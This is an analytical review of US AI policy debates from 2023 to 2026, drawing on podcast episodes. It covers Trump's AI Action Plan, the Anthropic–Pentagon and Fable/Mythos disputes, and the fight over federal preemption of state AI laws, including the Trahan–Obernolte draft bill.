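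Gerety went too far in saying that companies could now build "with no public input, with no state oversight". The plan's permitting measures and the July order deal with federal approvals and leave local zoning, tax deals and state regulation of utilities in place. But the administration wanted to exempt more data center projects from full environmental review, which is often residents' best chance to comment on a federal decision.

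There was more support for Woluchem's warning about fossil fuels. The plan singled out geothermal and nuclear power as new sources to embrace, but the permitting order, which she had not seen, also covered gas turbines and coal power equipment.

### Labor

Myers West dismissed the plan's promise of retraining as "a feint at economic populism". In her view, it offered workers new skills in exchange for jobs the policy would help eliminate. She wanted workers to decide whether and how employers introduced AI. Gerety noted that the plan did not discuss unions and relied on agencies the administration had gutted, such as the Department of Education.

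The plan went somewhat beyond retraining. It proposed a research hub at the Labor Department to study AI's effects on employment, and tax guidance to encourage employers to pay for AI training. These measures would help the government measure job losses and help workers adapt to them, but they wouldn't give employees a say over the technology, so the guests' main objection still applies.

Hendrix pointed out that unions disagreed, and that the construction trades were enthusiastic about building data centers. Woluchem replied that officials at a recent energy summit in Pittsburgh had talked at length about labor without including it. She thought they were offering people short-lived building work while the profits went elsewhere. Her criticism may be right, but it does not explain why the electricians' union should turn the work down.

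### Dominance and the race with China

Hendrix thought the plan aimed to use every form of American leverage to make the rest of the world adopt American AI. Myers West agreed that "dominance" was its central idea and called the arms race with China a self-serving public relations tactic. She said technology executives had invoked China whenever Congress came close to regulating them, including during debates on antitrust bills and the Algorithmic Accountability Act. Gerety suspected that investors who had spent too much on AI wanted the government to find them customers.

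That history is a reason to distrust companies when they invoke China, but a rivalry can be real even when companies exploit it. The guests did not discuss how close Chinese developers were or what it would mean if they took the lead. The plan also included tighter enforcement of chip export controls, which limit what Nvidia can sell. That fits poorly with Myers West's view that the plan reflected the industry's interests.

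The guests overstated how much Trump's export policy forces other countries to buy American technology. His export order offers foreign buyers packages of that technology with government support. The AI Action Plan does recommend tools such as tariffs, but against allies that sell China equipment the United States has restricted.

Hendrix returned to the subject ten days later in an episode with Graham Webster, a Stanford specialist in Chinese technology policy. China had published its own plan for global AI governance three days after the American one. The Tech Policy Press summary of that episode contrasts the US pursuit of "global dominance" with China's approach.

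### "Woke AI" and censorship

Gerety called the plan's section on ideological bias the start of "a censorship regime". Hendrix objected that some listeners would see it as the opposite, an attempt to stop companies from censoring their models. Gerety conceded that the wording could be read innocently, but based the charge on the administration's other actions, such as pressuring universities and refusing entry to people who had posted about Palestine. Myers West feared that the policy would encourage companies to build AI "wired toward racist outputs".

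The order that Trump signed later that day applies only to language models that federal agencies buy, and companies remain free to sell other models to everyone else. It requires models to be truthful and neutral, and forbids developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into them. The order still risks wider effects, since a company may find it easier to adjust one model for all its customers than to maintain a separate version for the government.

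It is harder to decide what counts as ideology. The order cites a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, an error caused by efforts to make images more diverse. Overton gives an example of the opposite problem. When the American Civil Liberties Union tested Amazon's facial recognition on members of Congress, people of color made up 20 percent of the members but 39 percent of the false matches. Correcting that disparity would make the system more accurate, so the order's own standard of truthfulness should support it. But the order also treats manipulating racial representation in a model's outputs as ideological, so a cautious supplier might avoid such corrections altogether.

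Stefan Padfield of the conservative Free Enterprise Project praised the order but argued that it failed to name the legal doctrine of disparate impact, which he considered one of the most important ways ideology enters AI, according to the National Center for Public Policy Research's *Stefan Padfield* (2025). He said the doctrine often pushes institutions to change outcomes until groups are statistically equal. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, similarly described state laws against algorithmic discrimination as "ideological meddling", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology*. The researchers on the April episode could show that outcomes differ between groups, but they could not determine from their data when the law should treat a difference as unfair.

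### Corporate and national interests, under two presidents

Myers West argued that the administration was "rubber-stamping" the corporate interest as the national one, and pointed to the people who wrote the plan: Sacks, a venture capitalist; Michael Kratsios, a former Scale AI executive; and Russell Vought, the budget director. Sacks and Kratsios signed the plan, but the third signatory was Marco Rubio, as national security adviser. Vought had a coordinating role under the January order. Myers West and more than 100 organizations had prepared a rival "People's AI Action Plan".

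Hendrix suggested that the government now seemed to see itself as serving technology companies in the hope that their success would become its own. Myers West agreed, saying this had begun under Biden, when national security adviser Jake Sullivan said the government needed to be a better customer to the industry. Hendrix cited Biden's 2024 national security memorandum on AI as another example and concluded that the plan in some ways continued Biden's approach.

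In his last week in office, Biden ordered agencies to make federal land available for AI data centers and required developers to match their electricity use with clean power. Trump revoked that order in July 2025 and changed the conditions, but kept the goal of making federal land available. Gerety also saw a difference between the two presidents. He said Biden's steps against large technology companies had been modest but important enough to make the companies furious.

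Others traced the continuity back to Trump's first term. Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix in April that Biden had kept and built on a Trump order that recognized bias in AI as a concern. On a Lawfare podcast, the law professor Aram Gavoor said that Trump was returning to his earlier baseline, which Biden had "built upon and shunted in a different direction". Gavoor's account fits the push for more AI in government, but the researchers who spoke in April had good reason to see a break in policy on bias.

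### Three episodes from 2026

Overton gave the show's harshest interpretation of Trump's AI policy on 18 January 2026. *How Trump's AI Policy Promotes Ethnonationalism* (Hendrix, 2026) summarizes his argument that the policy served a wider effort to define the nation by shared ancestry, culture and language. In the article on which the episode was based, he reasons that AI systems trained on unequal data reproduce inequality and favor majority culture by default, so a government that removes the safeguards is choosing that result. He proposes a law requiring federal agencies and contractors to use AI fairly.

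Overton documents the removal of safeguards thoroughly. His claim of a "coordinated legal strategy" relies more on inference from Trump's policies on immigration and diversity. Officials who believe the law should ignore race could have taken many of the same steps. He also overstates the July order when he writes that it barred agencies from buying AI adjusted to reduce racial bias, since he later says only that such adjustments could disqualify a developer. In his acknowledgments, he thanks Hendrix, Nelson, Venkatasubramanian and Olivier Sylvain, who had all taken part in the show's episodes on Trump's AI policy, so their agreement with him is not fully independent support.

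In the next dispute, Anthropic, a government supplier, refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded access for any lawful purpose, though its spokesman agreed that the uses Anthropic feared would be unlawful, according to Lawfare's *The Pentagon Goes to War With Anthropic* (2026). Hendrix was discussing the dispute with two guests on 27 February when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk.

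In *How to Think About the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Hendrix, 2026), Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice doubted the designation was legal. He said the relevant statute concerns sabotage by adversaries and requires the Pentagon to consider milder measures first, such as cancelling the contract. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations found it incoherent that Hegseth had barred military contractors from doing business with Anthropic while keeping its services for up to six months. She also questioned how Anthropic could tell whether customers were using its software for mass surveillance. Both guests wanted Congress to set the limits. Hendrix linked the dispute to the "woke AI" order. Hegseth had made a similar link in January, when he promised that the department's AI "will not be woke".

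On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both offline for every customer. Alex Stamos, a security expert and former head of security at Facebook, understood the government's concern to be that people could get around Fable's safeguards and use the model to find weaknesses in software. He had organized an open letter asking the administration to reverse the decision.

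In *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban* (Hendrix, 2026), Stamos argued that the government had enforced a standard it had never written down. When the Federal Aviation Administration grounds a Boeing aircraft, he said, Boeing knows which rules apply, why the regulator acted and what it must fix. Anthropic, by contrast, had received permission to release Fable, lost it on a Friday afternoon and did not know how to get it back. Stamos also said that competing models, including Chinese ones, could do the same things, so consistent enforcement would have banned most commercial models in the United States. He suggested that officials may have panicked about something they did not fully understand, or wanted to punish a company they disliked.

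The aircraft comparison supports written rules and due process, but aviation regulators have decades of accidents and tests to draw on, whereas Stamos himself called the available security evaluations "not fantastic". He doubted that regulating the underlying models would work, because anyone can download capable open ones. He preferred to start by regulating harmful consumer uses, such as apps that create fake nude images.

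Stamos differed from the Action Plan's critics on China. He warned that the directive could make the United States lose its position in a critical race, although he did not think only one side could win. Hendrix was uneasy about presenting American AI as the democratic alternative when American democracy was in doubt. He also said the scientific evaluations and public rulemaking proposed in the letter sounded a bit like Biden's approach.

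Both models were still offline when Stamos spoke to Hendrix on 16 June. Stamos advised officials to treat Anthropic's small changes to Fable's safeguards as a victory and lift the restrictions. Otherwise, he said, Anthropic might have to challenge the directive in court, and he thought the government's legal authority for it was very weak.

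## The dispute over overriding state AI laws

### The surge of state laws

In August 2023, Hendrix interviewed Katrina Zhu and Ben Winters of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), who had just published a review of state AI laws. In the episode's description, Tech Policy Press' *The State of State AI Laws* (2023), Hendrix noted that states had proposed and passed a surge of AI laws while no federal bill seemed close to becoming law. Both sides of the later dispute over preemption argued from these facts. Opponents said states had to act because Congress would not, and supporters said the number of state bills was the problem. EPIC has contested every federal move toward preemption since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

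### The ten-year moratorium

On 22 May 2025, the House passed Trump's budget bill by 215 votes to 214. One section barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. It set no federal rules to replace those laws. Three days later, the podcast released *Will a Moratorium on State AI Laws Advance in the US Senate?* (Hendrix and Lima-Strong, 2025), a short discussion between its host and a colleague who covered Congress.

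Hendrix presented the supporters' case through a recording of Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Obernolte said more than a thousand AI bills were pending in state legislatures, and that companies might soon face 50 states "going 50 different directions". He did not want AI to go unregulated, but argued that the Constitution lets only Congress regulate interstate commerce. That overstates the law, because states routinely regulate products from other states, and may do so as long as they do not discriminate against those states' businesses or burden interstate trade too heavily.

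Only a couple of dozen of the thousand bills passed that year, according to a guest on a July episode, so the total was also a poor measure of what companies had to obey. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute argued in the institute's *Trump's Big Beautiful Handout to the AI Industry* that the broadest state laws, in California and Colorado, mostly required companies to disclose when they were using AI. This understated Colorado's law, which also required companies to guard against discrimination. But Kak was right that many other state laws were narrow, covering political deepfakes or health insurers' use of AI.

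Representative Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, objected that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in a year, let alone in ten. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, wanted to protect Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts AI imitations of musicians. She said Congress could not call for a moratorium until it had passed its own protections.

Lima-Strong pointed out that the House text might lead states that wanted to keep regulating AI to turn civil rules into crimes, because it exempted laws with criminal penalties as well as laws that apply generally, such as a ban on fraud. He also explained that the moratorium could fail on procedural grounds. Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate but excludes provisions unrelated to the budget. They had attached the moratorium to money for modernizing the Commerce Department's computer systems,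 and the Senate's parliamentarian had to decide whether that tied it closely enough to the budget.

The Senate removed the moratorium from the bill on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Even Ted Cruz, its main Senate advocate, voted to remove it, so the count overstates how many senators opposed preemption in principle. R Street Institute's *Scaling Laws*, which describes a podcast discussion of the defeat, also mentions procedural hurdles, confusing wording and political maneuvering.

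### What the states were doing

Two weeks after the vote, Lima-Strong interviewed two specialists in state policy for *How US States Are Shaping AI Policy Amid Federal Debate* (Lima-Strong, 2025). One of them, Scott Babwah Brennen, who publishes annual reports on state technology policy, distinguished the thousand bills from the few dozen laws. Most of those laws were narrow, such as ones requiring labels on deceptive political ads or creating commissions to study AI.

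The other guest, Hayley Tsukayama, thought states learned from each other's failures. California's governor had vetoed a 2024 bill that would have required safety tests for the most advanced models. Brennen said the sponsors of New York's RAISE Act then left out some of that bill's least popular provisions, and the California sponsor borrowed from the RAISE Act for a new attempt. This history is some of the best evidence on the podcast for letting states experiment, though a company might see it as rules that keep changing.

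Brennen also saw the parties moving apart. A Texas Republican had introduced a broad bill on algorithmic discrimination but narrowed it to the government's use of AI after objections from his own party. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill. Both guests suspected that the word "discrimination" now put conservatives off.

Tsukayama predicted that Congress would have to offer something in exchange for preemption. She said state legislators had pushed back hard against a plan to "override all your laws and replace it with nothing". She also planned to watch for industry-backed bills that sounded strict but whose definitions exempted most companies.

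### A "softer moratorium" and the fight in Colorado

The AI Action Plan, published ten days after that episode, advised against directing "AI-related federal funding" to states with burdensome AI rules, while leaving states free to pass "prudent laws" that did not unduly restrict innovation. On the show, Hendrix called this a "softer moratorium". The plan could not cancel any state law, but a state might lose money by keeping one.

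Myers West expected agencies to consider both a state's laws and how actively its attorney general enforced them. She also said the policy might reach funding unrelated to AI. The plan's phrase "AI-related" suggests a narrower policy, but five months later Trump moved in the direction she predicted when he told the Commerce Department to study withholding rural broadband money.

In Colorado, companies weakened a state law without federal help. The state's 2024 AI Act required developers of high-risk systems to take reasonable steps against harms such as discrimination, partly by assessing their tools' impact. In August 2025, Lima-Strong discussed the lobbying over the act with Jesse Paul and Taylor Dolven of the Colorado Sun. Legislators in a special session could not agree on amendments and postponed the law from February to June 2026, according to the episode description (Tech Policy Press,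 *Inside the Lobbying Blitz Over Colorado's AI Law*, 2025).

Serena Oduro's article for the publication, *In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power*, blamed the delay on the industry's influence (Oduro, 2025). She warned that companies had gained another legislative session to get the law weakened or repealed. Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act* reported more than 150 lobbyists but described the outcome as a defeat for them because the law survived.

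Oduro's warning proved more accurate. In May 2026, legislators took up a replacement bill almost identical to a draft from a policy group that Governor Jared Polis had convened on the Colorado Chamber of Commerce's recommendation. The original law's sponsor blamed technology companies' "massive amounts of money", according to Colorado Newsline's *'Massive amounts of money' doomed Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026).

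Troutman Pepper Locke's *Colorado AI Act Faces Potential Changes in Special Legislative Session* (2025) quotes the lawyer David Stauss as saying that an earlier amendment failed partly because developers and deployers, the businesses that use AI systems, could not agree on who was responsible for a model after its release. The same question became central to the federal debate a year later.

### The December order and Sylvain's case against it

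Lima-Strong had predicted in May that the moratorium would return in a must-pass bill, and Myers West had expected a revival in the fall. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were again promoting preemption language in November. They tried to add it to a defense spending bill and failed.

Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December. It directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to issue a policy statement against some of them. It also called for a study of broadband funding and a proposal to Congress. According to WBHM's *Trump is trying to preempt state AI laws via an executive order*, Trump argued that the United States needed a unified policy to compete with China, where President Xi Jinping could simply decide. Sacks said the administration would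 leave child safety laws alone and oppose only "the most onerous" rules.

The administration had two main legal theories. The first was that state AI laws unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce. Courts have long held that the Constitution limits such burdens even where Congress has passed no law. The second relied on the federal ban on deceptive business practices. Under this theory, a state that makes a company alter a model's truthful answers is requiring the company to deceive its customers, so federal law should prevail.

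Olivier Sylvain, a law professor at Fordham, argued on the show that week that the order would fail. Hendrix posted the interview as audio with a transcript to follow, so the written source for the argument is Sylvain's article, *Why Trump's AI EO Will be DOA in Court* (Sylvain, 2025).

Sylvain began by pointing out that the Justice Department and the FTC must act within the laws Congress has given them, whatever executive orders Trump signs. The Brennan Center similarly noted that lawsuits need a basis in a federal statute or the Constitution.

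Sylvain argued that agencies cannot override valid state rules unless Congress has clearly authorized them to. He cited *Gonzales v. Oregon*, a 2006 Supreme Court case about Oregon's law allowing doctors to prescribe lethal drugs to terminally ill patients. The Justice Department had declared that this was not a legitimate medical use under federal drug law. The court ruled against the department, partly because Congress had not clearly given it that power. Sylvain said the department would have an even weaker case on AI, because no federal statute came close to addressing state regulation of it.

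That precedent is strong against an agency that tries to cancel state laws by declaration. It is less useful against a constitutional lawsuit, because a judge decides whether the state law is valid and the department needs no AI statute. Sylvain's answer to the commerce argument therefore matters more, and he conceded that there was "something to the argument". Three decades ago, a court struck down a New York law on online pornography because it burdened other states. But companies can now detect where users are and adapt their services to each state, which Sylvain thought greatly reduced the problem. Adapting by state works for a chatbot's warnings or an app's age checks, but less well for rules about how a company trains a model that it offers everywhere.

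Sylvain considered the FTC's policy statement the most credible part of the strategy, but still doubted it. The commission's power over deception mainly covers scams and false advertising, and he argued that AI outputs generally cannot be proved true or false because they depend on which variables a company chooses. This describes a score that ranks job applicants well, but it fits a chatbot less well because many of a chatbot's factual answers can be checked.

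Other lawyers shared Sylvain's overall judgment. Axios' *Why Trump's AI executive order could crumble in court* (2025) reported that legal experts considered the order's reading of the Constitution flimsy. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union objected to the funding threat, telling Government Technology that the government could not retroactively change the conditions of grants to states.

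The administration went ahead, and on 9 January 2026 Attorney General Pam Bondi announced a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with the order's policy, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Legal Hurdles Await Trump's AI Executive Order*. The Brennan Center thought nearly all state AI laws in effect would survive, reasoning that the industry had sued over several and presumably would have challenged any other weak ones. But companies may leave a law alone because it costs them little, so their decision not to sue is limited evidence that it is constitutional. Companies also have their own legal arguments against state laws. Brennen had said on the July episode that he believed courts had blocked all the recent state laws requiring age checks on social media.

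*Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) reports that the White House's March 2026 legislative framework called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and that the administration defended it by citing "woke" laws in Democratic states, such as Colorado's AI Act and New York's RAISE Act. A statute would avoid most of Sylvain's objections.

### Trahan's conditions for preemption

On 4 June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Hendrix invited both to explain it. Trahan appeared, but Obernolte, the Republican who had defended the moratorium a year earlier, did not.

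Trahan's rule was that she would accept preemption only in exchange for "the strongest possible federal standard". Without a meaningful standard, she said, preemption "is a moratorium". Blackburn and Tsukayama had made much the same objection in 2025. The interview, published by Tech Policy Press on 14 June, covered what the draft offered in return:

- **Development and deployment.** The draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate what happens when a model is released and afterwards, including the design of AI products and their use in hiring, housing, credit and health care.
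- **Savings clauses.** These provisions preserve state laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights, other laws that apply generally, and the common law, under which people sue for injuries. Trahan said existing cases against Meta and OpenAI could proceed.
- **Expiry.** Preemption would last three years, until December 2029 if the bill passed in 2026. Trahan wanted to avoid repeating Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for users' posts, which she said Congress had never been forced to re-evaluate.
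- **Revenue threshold.** The main duties would apply to companies that have trained a frontier model and earn at least $500 million a year. That would include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.
- **Independent audits.** Outside organizations would work inside these companies to test models and check safety procedures. States could receive the findings and refer violations for enforcement.

The draft would also protect whistleblowers and authorize more money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body. The increase, from $15 million to $100 million a year, is less than sevenfold, though Trahan described it as tenfold. Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

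The bill is a much better offer to the states than the 2025 moratorium, which imposed no federal duties. It is less clear whether it meets Trahan's own test. She called the bill an "opening bid" and its scope "deliberately narrow", which is hard to reconcile with the strongest possible standard. Lawyers at DLA Piper thought its rules for frontier developers drew on laws in California, New York and Illinois, so the states would partly be getting a national version of rules some of them already had.

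Trahan wanted the revenue threshold to spare startups and researchers, and said she was still considering the figure. But revenue is an imperfect measure of danger, because a well-funded company can train a powerful model before it has many customers. If preemption also covers state rules for companies below the threshold, such a company could escape both state and federal rules on how it builds models.

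### A companion app as a test

Hendrix asked how the line between development and deployment would apply to an AI companion app that harms minors, and whether a state would have to regulate the company offering the app rather than the model's developer. Trahan said she wanted such state laws to work, but conceded that the line was "genuinely difficult" to draw in legislation. She asked critics to show her where the wording failed, and noted that the European Union's AI Act also has separate rules for general-purpose models.

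If the state required the app to check users' ages, remind them that they were talking to a machine and interrupt conversations about self-harm, those rules should survive because they concern a released product and its design. If the state instead told developers to remove sexual role-play from training data, or to test every model for harm to children before release, it would be regulating development and would probably lose.

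The hardest case is a law that bans companion apps from encouraging self-harm but lets the company decide how to comply. The law is written to regulate the product, but retraining the model may be the only reliable way to comply, so a developer could argue that the state was indirectly regulating development. A company that makes both the model and the app could retrain the model itself, but a small business that rents its model from a larger company might only be able to add filters or withdraw the app.

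Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, had raised a similar problem with that state's AI Act. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318* (Weiser, 2025), he argued that developers should assess the risks of discrimination, because many deployers were unprepared to do so and policing them all would be very hard. Trahan's line would leave states with clear authority over deployers, the group Weiser thought least able to assess those risks. Under the savings clauses, parents could still sue after an injury, but a state would find it harder to require the developer to prevent it.

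### Objections, support and the bill's prospects

The consumer groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge and the union federation AFL-CIO quickly criticized the preemption clause. One safety group complained instead that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Trahan answered the unions by pointing to the draft's section on work. Employers planning mass layoffs would have to disclose whether AI was a substantial factor and estimate how many jobs it had eliminated. The Labor Department would study AI's effects and track at least 15 exposed occupations. Trahan called this "a labor argument, not a chamber of commerce argument" and said the issue was whether workers had any power over the change. But these measures would give workers information rather than power, a weakness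 they shared with the Action Plan's labor proposals.

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had led a bipartisan House task force on AI with Obernolte, also opposed the draft. He and his fellow co-chairs of the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". In December, Lieu had objected that an executive order could not preempt state authority. That argument does not apply to an act of Congress, so his disagreement with Trahan was about what states should get in return, or whether they should give up that authority at all.

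Two industry associations, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft, as did two Democrats and two Republicans in the House. Obernolte argued in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) that a clear federal framework would encourage innovation while protecting Americans from new risks. Trahan added that if Congress did nothing, the largest AI companies would set the rules themselves, as she believed had happened with social media.

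On 23 July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill based on part of the draft, with Trahan as a cosponsor. It kept the audits and added reports on serious safety incidents. Its sponsors said national standards would prevent a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). House committees approved eleven AI bills that summer, but none had reached the full House by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

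Congress had passed neither the broad draft nor the FRONTIER Act by early December 2026. Bills that have not become law lapse when the new Congress begins in January, and Democrats will then control both houses. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected the patchwork of state laws to continue but thought the election could lead to a federal standard. Any such law would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, saw that requirement as a chance for lighter regulation.
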